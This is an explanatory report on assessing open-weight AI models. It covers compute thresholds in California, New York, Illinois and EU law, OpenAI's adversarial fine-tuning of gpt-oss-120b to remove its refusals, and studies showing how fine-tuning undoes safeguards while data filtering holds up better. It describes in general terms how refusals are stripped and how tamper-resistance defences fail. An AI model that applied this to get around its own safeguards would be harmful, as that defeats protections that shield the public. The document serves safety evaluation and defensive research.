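| Law | Which models or developers | Applies from | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | Public risk framework and a public report at release |
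| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | 1 January 2027 | Public risk framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Start of 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | 2 August 2025 | Public summary of training content, and technical documents for regulators and business users |

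SB 53 is the most useful of the four to someone collecting safety documents. Any developer of a model above the threshold must publish a report by the time it releases the model, with basic information such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also publish a risk framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety, but they must explain the redactions.

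SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which describes an open-weight release well. But even full compliance would leave much of the eight-item checklist blank, because the law calls for risk assessments and their results without specifying tests with refusals removed, adversarial fine-tuning or data filtering. A developer could comply with a summary that earns only the mark "claimed" on several items.

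New York modelled the final version of its law largely on California's, including the 10²⁶ threshold. Developers with over $500 million in revenue face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law is similar, but it was the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit could provide the outside review that most documents lack, but it would examine the company's compliance and might not repeat tests of a particular model.

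The EU AI Act applies to American developers that make their models available in Europe. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies building on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights, architecture and usage information public, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

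This exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Unless the developer successfully contests that presumption, it must evaluate and adversarially test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or tampering. Developers send the evaluation results mainly to the EU's AI Office. Under the voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties, which Meta declined to sign, they publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

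"Open source" is also a narrower category here than "open-weight", because the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Meta's Muse Model License is probably excluded because larger companies need an agreement before selling access to Muse Spark Open. Apache 2.0 and MIT, which most of the other developers use, would qualify.

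### How much training reaches the thresholds

A common estimate of training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each token requires about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to change the parameter. Using the total parameter count for a mixture-of-experts model would make C far too high.

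Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 6 × 55 billion = 3.3 × 10¹¹ operations. Dividing the thresholds by that number gives:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 303 trillion tokens

10²⁵ ÷ (3.3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 30 trillion tokens

NVIDIA used about 20 trillion tokens in the first stage of training, or roughly 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about two-thirds of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of California's. The same calculation shows how much training other models would need to reach these thresholds.

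| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55B | 30 trillion | 303 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open | 42B | 40 trillion | 397 trillion |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 54 trillion | 538 trillion |
| Beam | 23B | 72 trillion | 725 trillion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1B | 327 trillion | 3,268 trillion |

These figures assume that all the compute goes into ordinary training on text. SB 53 also counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of compute, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task as well as learn from them. New York's definition largely follows SB 53's, and the results are the same for Illinois if it counts compute the same way.

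The EU counts still more computing. The AI Act's explanatory text includes all computing intended to improve a model before deployment, and names fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as examples. For Nemotron 3 Ultra to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the later stages and any synthetic data would have to add about 3.4 × 10²⁴, roughly half the first stage's total. That is possible, so the first-stage figure alone doesn't establish whether the model falls below the threshold.

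A customer who retrains a downloaded model doesn't usually take on the original developer's EU duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, the customer counts as the developer of a new model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, that threshold would be at least 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

### Which releases probably fall outside

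Many models were released before these rules took effect. SB 53 did not require release reports for models published in 2025, and the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in effect for any model released by December 2026. The EU duties began three days before gpt-oss came out, but models already on the European market, such as Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

Of the 2026 releases, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL are almost certainly below 10²⁶ because they have so few active parameters. Nemotron 3 Ultra and Beam are probably below it too. Muse Spark Open is less certain because Meta could have used a great deal of reinforcement learning, but reaching 10²⁶ would take the equivalent of nearly 400 trillion training tokens. Muse Spark Open may well exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Meta's card for the earlier Llama 4 Scout reports about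 40 trillion training tokens, and the same amount would bring Muse Spark Open to that threshold before any later training.

Without a count of its active parameters, it is harder to tell whether Amazon's Ergo reached 10²⁶ training operations. Even with 100 trillion training tokens, it would need about 167 billion active parameters to do so.

Compute is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is an imperfect guide to danger. A small model can learn from the outputs of a much larger one, and SB 53's definition does not expressly count the larger model's training compute. Many open-weight models are also designed to be cheap to run, so they have few active parameters and their estimated training compute is low, however capable they are.

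A large company can have duties under SB 53 without having to publish a report on its open model. OpenAI, Google and Meta probably count as large frontier developers because of their hosted models, and so must publish risk frameworks. But those frameworks only have to cover models above the law's compute threshold, so they can leave out a smaller open-weight model. Startups such as Reflection probably fall below the revenue limit, and Ai2's models are far below the compute threshold. A risk report on one of these models is therefore probably voluntary, even if the new laws influenced the decision to write it.

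## Checking a worst-case estimate: OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, the day it released the gpt-oss weights, OpenAI published a study of how dangerous other people could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. No American law required the company to publish a risk report on gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the model to stop it from refusing requests and to make it better at biology and hacking. The paper calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

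### The reasoning behind the test

Earlier developers, including Google with Gemma and Meta with Llama 3, estimated the harm from their open models by counting how often the models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests the model as released, when a determined attacker will alter it. They propose that the developer make such alterations before release, measure the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release the model.

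The argument first assumes that hostile users will retrain the model. This is easy to accept because people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

The worst-case estimate also assumes that the developer can retrain the model at least as well as an attacker could. Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI used its best reinforcement learning methods, which few outsiders could have matched in 2025. However, it had to finish before the release, while attackers can keep trying for years.

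The tests must then measure the harm the retrained model could do. Nobody can check this directly by making a weapon, so most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes, such as finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure.

Finally, the developer needs to define a level of danger that would change its decision. OpenAI's risk framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" level for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches this level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. The study leaves the final judgement to OpenAI's wider review process, so its results were only part of the case for release.

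### The biology results

OpenAI first fine-tuned the model, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. For the biology version, OpenAI also trained the model to search the web and to work through specialist biology material.

The company then ran four tests of its own. The human scores in the table come from people with doctorates in relevant fields, or from OpenAI's estimates of what such experts would score.

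| Test | Task | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the human score |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things that mostly only practitioners know | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a higher baseline | Below both |
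| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

The released model scored about 0% on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, but the adversarially fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts. A reader who saw only the released model's score would have concluded that the model contained no dangerous knowledge.

OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that it had judged to be below High. It used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by evading the hosted model's safeguards. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and worse on the other three tests. SecureBio, which also tested the fine-tuned model, found a smaller difference. Across four of SecureBio's tests, the model performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly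 three to five points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with two newer Chinese open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, though often by a small margin. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of all three Chinese models even before the biology training.

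### The cybersecurity results

For the hacking version, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and gave it a command line and a web browser. It then tested the model on professional-level challenges excluded from training and on five simulated computer networks, where the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish.

The extra training made little difference. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and was three percentage points below o3's. The original model had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It also rarely used the browser. Most of its failures came from misjudging how long commands would take, making mistakes with its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with hacking.

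Other ways of drawing out the capability added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them at least once. They consider that many attempts feasible for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but likely to deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

On the simulated networks, every model scored zero without help. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each test, which leaves room for a true success rate of almost 10% per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, the measure OpenAI reports, would be

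1 − 0.905¹² ≈ 0.70

So the trials alone can't rule out that the model would usually succeed within 12 attempts. The kinds of mistakes it made are better evidence that it was a weak attacker.

### What else the model card discloses

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains most of the same results and summarizes the release decision. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in biological and chemical risk or in cybersecurity.

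The card and the study disagree in places. In the card, o3 scores highest on Tacit Knowledge, but in the study the fine-tuned gpt-oss beats it by one point. The study implies that models had some success on the simulated networks when given hints, while the card reports none. One likely reason is that the study used a nearly finished checkpoint and the card used the release version. The differences are small, but it helps to name the source document when quoting a score.

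The card also reports content-safety tests of both sizes of gpt-oss. On prompts designed to get around refusals, the larger model gave safe responses 98% to 99% of the time. On realistic conversations about non-violent crime, it scored 69%, compared with 66% for OpenAI's hosted o4-mini. Both gpt-oss models were generally worse than o4-mini at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. These results are useful to a company building a product, but they are of little use for judging what an attacker could do by retraining the model.

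OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on its fine-tuning method. They were SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. With their work included, the eight-item checklist looks like this:

| Item | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous domains tested | Reviewed by outsiders for biology; reported with method and result for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | SecureBio ran its own biology tests |
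| Tests with refusals removed | Reviewed by outsiders | METR asked for refusal data and accepted what OpenAI published |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Reviewed by outsiders | Three reviewers commented on the method, but none repeated the training |
| Data filtering | Claimed for the filter; reported with method and result for the reduction in biology data | OpenAI gives no figure for how much the filter removed |
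| Tested durability of safeguards | Reported with method and result | Further training removed nearly all refusals |
| Outside review | Reviewed by outsiders | METR published its own account |
| A stated release rule | Claimed | OpenAI names the High level but does not publish the scores that would reach it |
| Arrangements after release | None found in the card or the study, 6 December 2026 | |

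OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove dangerous material from gpt-oss's training data, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was trained without the same reduction, and found that the reduction had no substantial effect on biology scores.

The mark for durability is high even though the safeguard failed, because the marks measure disclosure. The disclosure would be more useful if OpenAI had said how much training it took to remove the refusals.

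### METR's review

METR examined whether OpenAI's experiments were good enough to show that a malicious person could not raise gpt-oss-120b to High. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or the fine-tuning, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The reviewers worked from an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and records of tests on o4-mini, which OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. They also met with the researchers, for an hour according to the card. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b after receiving the reviewers' comments. METR later read the published study, but its account doesn't mention any access to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

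METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. Several of the 17 concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A model's rating could therefore depend heavily on it. In response, OpenAI corrected problems that had inflated ProtocolQA scores and retested all the models. It also added training on faulty laboratory procedures so that the fine-tuned model would practise the skill ProtocolQA measures. These changes made the estimate more credible, since the fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts after training aimed at its main weakness.

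METR also asked OpenAI to describe the attacker's assumed resources, separate refusals from real failures, and show how scores changed with more attempts. It considers all three done. The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for rating a model High. METR considers this request only partly addressed, while OpenAI's card lists it as implemented.

When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but it didn't disclose what they were, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. This matters for the Tacit Knowledge results because every model that OpenAI tested beat the 63% baseline and none beat the 80% one, so a reader needs to know which baseline counts. The 54% baseline for ProtocolQA is also labelled inconsistently, as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile in the study and as a "consensus"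 score in the card.

The two organisations' totals are also hard to reconcile. METR's table shows that OpenAI implemented eight of METR's 17 recommendations, but its text says OpenAI reported implementing nine. The card gives only combined totals for all the reviewers. It says OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. It says that these terms did not change its conclusions, but also that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final study. The review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its experiments, but it can't confirm that the model was below High, because METR never learned the threshold for High.

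### How far the estimate can be trusted

OpenAI made a serious attempt but did not test the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist datasets were fairly small and their cyber data contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by having one model direct several others.

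The researchers also didn't try restoring the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. According to the card, the original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is within the attacker's assumed budget range. An attacker with that much money could afford a great deal of additional training on biology texts, and such training is probably the most important experiment missing from the study.

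Tse and colleagues argue that developers should consider many kinds of alteration besides fine-tuning, such as merging a model with another or editing its weights directly. These would have done little more to remove refusals here, because fine-tuning had already removed nearly all of them. These alterations would matter more if they gave the model new abilities.

Better tools are a more general problem, since the weights stay the same while the software around them improves. Research by Lyptus, summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, shows how much a test's budget can matter. When GPT-5.3 Codex, a hosted OpenAI model, could use ten million tokens instead of two million, the hacking tasks it could handle went from those that take humans 3.1 hours to those that take 10.5. The gain for gpt-oss might be much smaller,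 because extra attempts helped it only modestly. But many of its failures involved managing time and tools, which better software could help with.

Several risks received less attention or none. OpenAI tested self-improvement (the ability to do AI research) only on the ordinary model, because it thought fine-tuning was unlikely to bring the model close to High. The tests listed under biological and chemical risk are all about biology, and the study doesn't cover large-scale manipulation or loss of human control. OpenAI also did not apply the fine-tuning to gpt-oss-20b. This omission is reasonable if the smaller model is weaker in every dangerous domain, which its general benchmark scores suggest but don't prove.

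Staying below o3's capability level is reassuring only if o3 was itself safely below OpenAI's High threshold, and METR describes o3 as close to that threshold. On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI published its report on ChatGPT Agent, a hosted model that it chose to treat as High in biology.

Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because OpenAI used in-house data and software. It also withheld the altered weights and the details of the training because they would help attackers. Other researchers can still download gpt-oss-120b and try their own methods. Producing a more dangerous version would show that OpenAI's estimate was too low, but failing to produce one would be only weak evidence that the estimate was right.

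### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger from models already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The comparison favoured gpt-oss because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and gave it web access in most of the tests. With the same treatment, the Chinese models would probably have scored higher, which would make the marginal risk of gpt-oss even smaller.

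Scores don't measure everything a release adds, though. Wallace and colleagues mention that models can also differ in how easy they are to run and fine-tune. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, which makes it much cheaper to use than DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2. A model can therefore give more people access to a dangerous capability without beating the highest existing score.

The main objection is that the comparison moves. Suppose that a developer may release any model that scores at most ε points above the best existing open model, whose score is B. The new model then becomes the standard for the next release. After n releases that use the full allowance, the best open model scores

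B + nε

If ε is three points, ten releases raise the score by 30 points, and no single developer has taken more than a small step.

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and its follow-up tests showed that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The marginal risk of gpt-oss therefore fell within weeks, although the model's abilities had hardly changed.

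Wallace and colleagues recommend combining the comparison with a fixed limit, warning that a series of releases could gradually reach High or Critical without any clear jump. OpenAI applied both tests to gpt-oss, but it keeps the fixed limit private, so outsiders can't check it.

Another reply is that withholding a model achieves little if other developers will release something equally capable. This is somewhat persuasive for American companies, because the strongest open models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models in general capability, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Releasing a model that trails the best open one by almost three months is unlikely to add much capability. The argument is weaker for the developer of the strongest open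 model, and it assumes that one company's release doesn't encourage or help the others. Any developer can make this argument, including the one whose releases others cite to justify their own.

Supporters of open models can also point to the benefits for defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, accept that a capable open model can help people secure their systems, even though they work for Anthropic, which competes with open models. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends on how quickly defenders act. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000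 each.

In August 2025, no model that OpenAI tested could complete an attack on the company's simulated networks without help. By September 2026, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own.

The biology standard has also risen. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GPT-5.5 dates from 2026, so open models have probably passed the level that OpenAI treated as High in July 2025. If so, OpenAI's two tests now conflict. A new American model equal to GLM-5.2 in biology would pose almost no marginal risk, but a developer that withheld the weights of every model rated High could not release it.

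The marginal-risk argument is a sound way to estimate what one release changes if the comparison is fair and current, but it is not enough to show that the total risk is acceptable. A developer that relies on it alone in late 2026 could justify releasing a far more dangerous model than gpt-oss.

### Whether anyone has published a comparable estimate

Wallace and colleagues hoped their method would guide other developers' open releases. However, general searches of research papers and news on 6 December 2026 found no comparable estimate from another developer, or from OpenAI for a later open model. These searches did not cover each company's model cards, where a developer might well report such a test in a few paragraphs.

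### When open models might match a "Critical" closed model

OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called Critical. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its hosted Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. OpenAI wrote that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone directing each step.

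The research group Epoch AI has estimated how far open models trail in this field. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), published on 16 October, GLM-5.3 was the best open model on the group's index of cyber capability. It scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. If the same delay applies to Astra, then

1 September 2026 + 6 to 7 months = 1 March to 1 April 2027

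This is an extrapolation, not a forecast by Epoch AI or OpenAI. Other estimates of the delay give different dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the gap has narrowed since 2025.

| Estimate of the delay | Length | Extrapolated date |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Barry, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | March to April 2027 |
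| AISI, cybersecurity, recent models | 4–7 months | January to April 2027 |
| AISI, cybersecurity, most of 2025 | 6–10 months | March to July 2027 |
| Lyptus, cybersecurity, as reported by The Decoder | 5.7 months | Late February 2027 |
| Raschka, general capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka, general capability, Ergo | 177 days | 25 February 2027 |

The cybersecurity estimates deserve more weight than the general ones because a model can be close to the best closed models overall but further behind at hacking. For example, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

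The calculation assumes that the delay stays the same, but a sudden advance by the closed developers would lengthen it, and better training methods among open developers could shorten it. The starting date is also uncertain, because OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September but had built the model earlier.

An open model could also reach the Critical level before it matches Astra's score, if Astra is well above the threshold. The estimates also mostly compare models as their developers released them. Fine-tuning added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability in 2025, but it might add more to a more capable model, and a fine-tuned version could then reach the Critical level before the released one.

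## Checking claims that safeguards survive modification

OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals with further training, and anyone else with the weights can try the same. A developer that wanted to release a more dangerous model would need a safeguard that still worked after other people changed the weights. Research groups have reported such safeguards since at least 2024, but most of those added after a model's main training have failed under longer or more varied tests. Filtering the training data has held up better, although it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.

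### What a downloader can do to each safeguard

People who download a model can leave out the filters that screen prompts and answers, so tests run with those filters on don't show how the model behaves without them.

Removing trained refusals takes little further training. In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues altered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. An automatic grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. The researchers got every model above 0.74 while keeping at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. In a smaller trial, refusals in models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters took about as little effort to remove, with training on only 64 examples. Users can also weaken refusals by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless material made models more willing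 to help with harmful requests.

Some researchers add training meant to make a model resist tampering. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen of these defences into two strategies. One is meant to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour during an attack. The other lets the model learn but is meant to make its general abilities collapse, which would leave the attacker with a useless model.

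A related technique, unlearning, is meant to erase knowledge that a model already has. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that one method had supposedly erased, so the knowledge was evidently still in the weights.

If an attacker removes the refusals from a model trained on filtered data, the model will respond to dangerous questions but often lacks the knowledge to answer them correctly. To add that knowledge, the attacker has to train the model on the missing subject, which requires suitable text as well as computing power.

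Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this harder. They add that even thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that cost, more than skill, may be the main obstacle for an attacker who can get engineering help from an AI model. A useful durability claim therefore includes how much effort the safeguard withstood.

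### How researchers test durability

A durability test simulates an attack, so its result depends on how hard the testers try. Most testers fine-tune the model on harmful examples. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this is too narrow, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals, which takes far fewer resources than retraining it. Hossain and colleagues used nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data and one method that leaves the weights unchanged.

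They also ran 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result among those where the model's general-knowledge score fell by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the worst result can be misleading. One 8-billion-parameter model became highly compliant, but its general-knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, and a model damaged that badly would probably be little help to an attacker.

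The amount of training in an attack can reverse the conclusion about whether a safeguard survives. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack of at most 64 training steps, with 2% harmful examples. Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After full-strength fine-tuning, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence they had tuned in this way. A step is one update to the weights, and the amount of text per step can vary widely, so a report should give the number of examples or tokens as well as the number of steps.

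It also matters whether the testers measured refusal or capability. The grader in *TamperBench* mainly shows whether a model gives detailed and convincing answers to harmful requests. A filtered model could be rated unsafe on such a test for giving confident, detailed answers that are wrong. The accuracy of the answers after the attack is a better measure for claims about dangerous knowledge. A developer can provide both measures, as the report on the Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) does in part. Its testers tried versions with and without refusals and found that neither gave useful help with the military and other dual-use topics they examined.

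Testers need to repeat the attack because fine-tuning involves chance. They also need to try it on several models because results can vary between model families. After tampering, instruction-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their base versions, while instruction-trained Llama 3 models were generally more harmful than theirs. Testers should also run the same attack on an undefended copy of the model. If both copies end up equally harmful, the defence failed, however long the attack took.

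### Early results that weakened

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks so that it will resist real ones. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas a few steps had been enough to remove earlier safeguards.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the original conclusions did not hold when the random starting point, training software, prompt format or fine-tuning data changed. None of these changes requires an especially clever attacker. Qi and colleagues warned against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state.

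TAR also greatly lowered the model's general-knowledge score. In *TamperBench*, the version that TAR's inventors published scored about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the same model without TAR. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. Its worst harmfulness score after tampering was only 0.12 lower than that of the model without TAR. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it slightly reduced the average harmfulness of one and had no effect on the other two.

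Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker fine-tunes a defended model for longer. They applied each of six defences to four models, then fine-tuned the defended models on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Each run went through the examples three times, for 3,375 steps. They repeated this at three settings for how strongly each step changed the weights, and all 72 runs on defended models made the model more harmful. On Llama 3.1, at the strongest setting, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on the harmfulness scale, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

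One defence, VAA, did hold on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping its score for harmful behaviour at or below 0.069 throughout. But the defended Zephyr was less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on a set of general tests against 0.664 without the defence. On another model, VAA allowed much more harmful behaviour, though the attack also damaged the model's abilities. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once and used a single set of harmful examples, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the pattern across 72 runs is stronger evidence.

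Papers on newer methods continue to report improvements, often against small attacks. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model relearned much of the biology that an ordinary unlearning method had suppressed after training on just 60 examples, and it answered 63% of the test questions correctly. With the new method added, it answered 36% correctly. The difference is large, but an attacker who can collect 60 examples can probably collect more. Zloczower and colleagues used 150 times as many. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still gave several hundred steps as the limit outside testers had found for tamper-resistant unlearning.

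### The "Deep Ignorance" study

The best-known evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team trained several models from scratch that differed only in their safeguards, to see the effect of removing text about dangerous biology. O'Brien and Casper are also the first two names on the survey by Casper and colleagues, so its favourable account of filtering is not independent support.

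Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialised material. These models are small by 2026 standards. Nemotron 3 Ultra has about 80 times as many parameters, and its first training stage used about 36 times as many tokens.

The filter could work in two stages. The first selected any training document containing at least two key terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. In the second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents used the full text of each selected document to determine whether to remove it. Running the classifier took 0.83% of the computing used to train the model.

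The strictest version removed every document that the list of terms flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of the documents in the first part of training and 9.36% in the second. A milder version used the classifier in the second part only, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

To see what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, the quiz on which Amazon tested Nova Premier. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and made a second test of 1,076 questions that didn't show the options. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. (The 46% figure is also a reason to be careful with other developers' scores on the full quiz.)

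The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. They fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens from the same collection of scientific documents that had supplied the key terms. Each step used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the attack took about

305,000,000 ÷ (16 × 2,048) ≈ 9,300 steps

which fits the "up to 10,000 steps" that the study reports. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end. By the researchers' estimate, they withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, while it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

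The attack was cheap in absolute terms. It took 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 processors, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each. The 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the number used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much fine-tuning and that an attacker could easily afford more. They expect good training text to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

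An attacker could have another AI model write the text, but only a model that already knew the subject would help much, and the attacker might then prefer to use that model directly. Filtering therefore protects most when the filtered model is more capable than any unfiltered model people can download.

The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology when they tested general knowledge, common sense about physical objects and everyday situations, and reading comprehension. They left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of harmless knowledge because these subjects overlap too much with the removed material. The study therefore doesn't show how much less useful a filtered model would be to a virologist, who might well want an open-weight model to work with private data.

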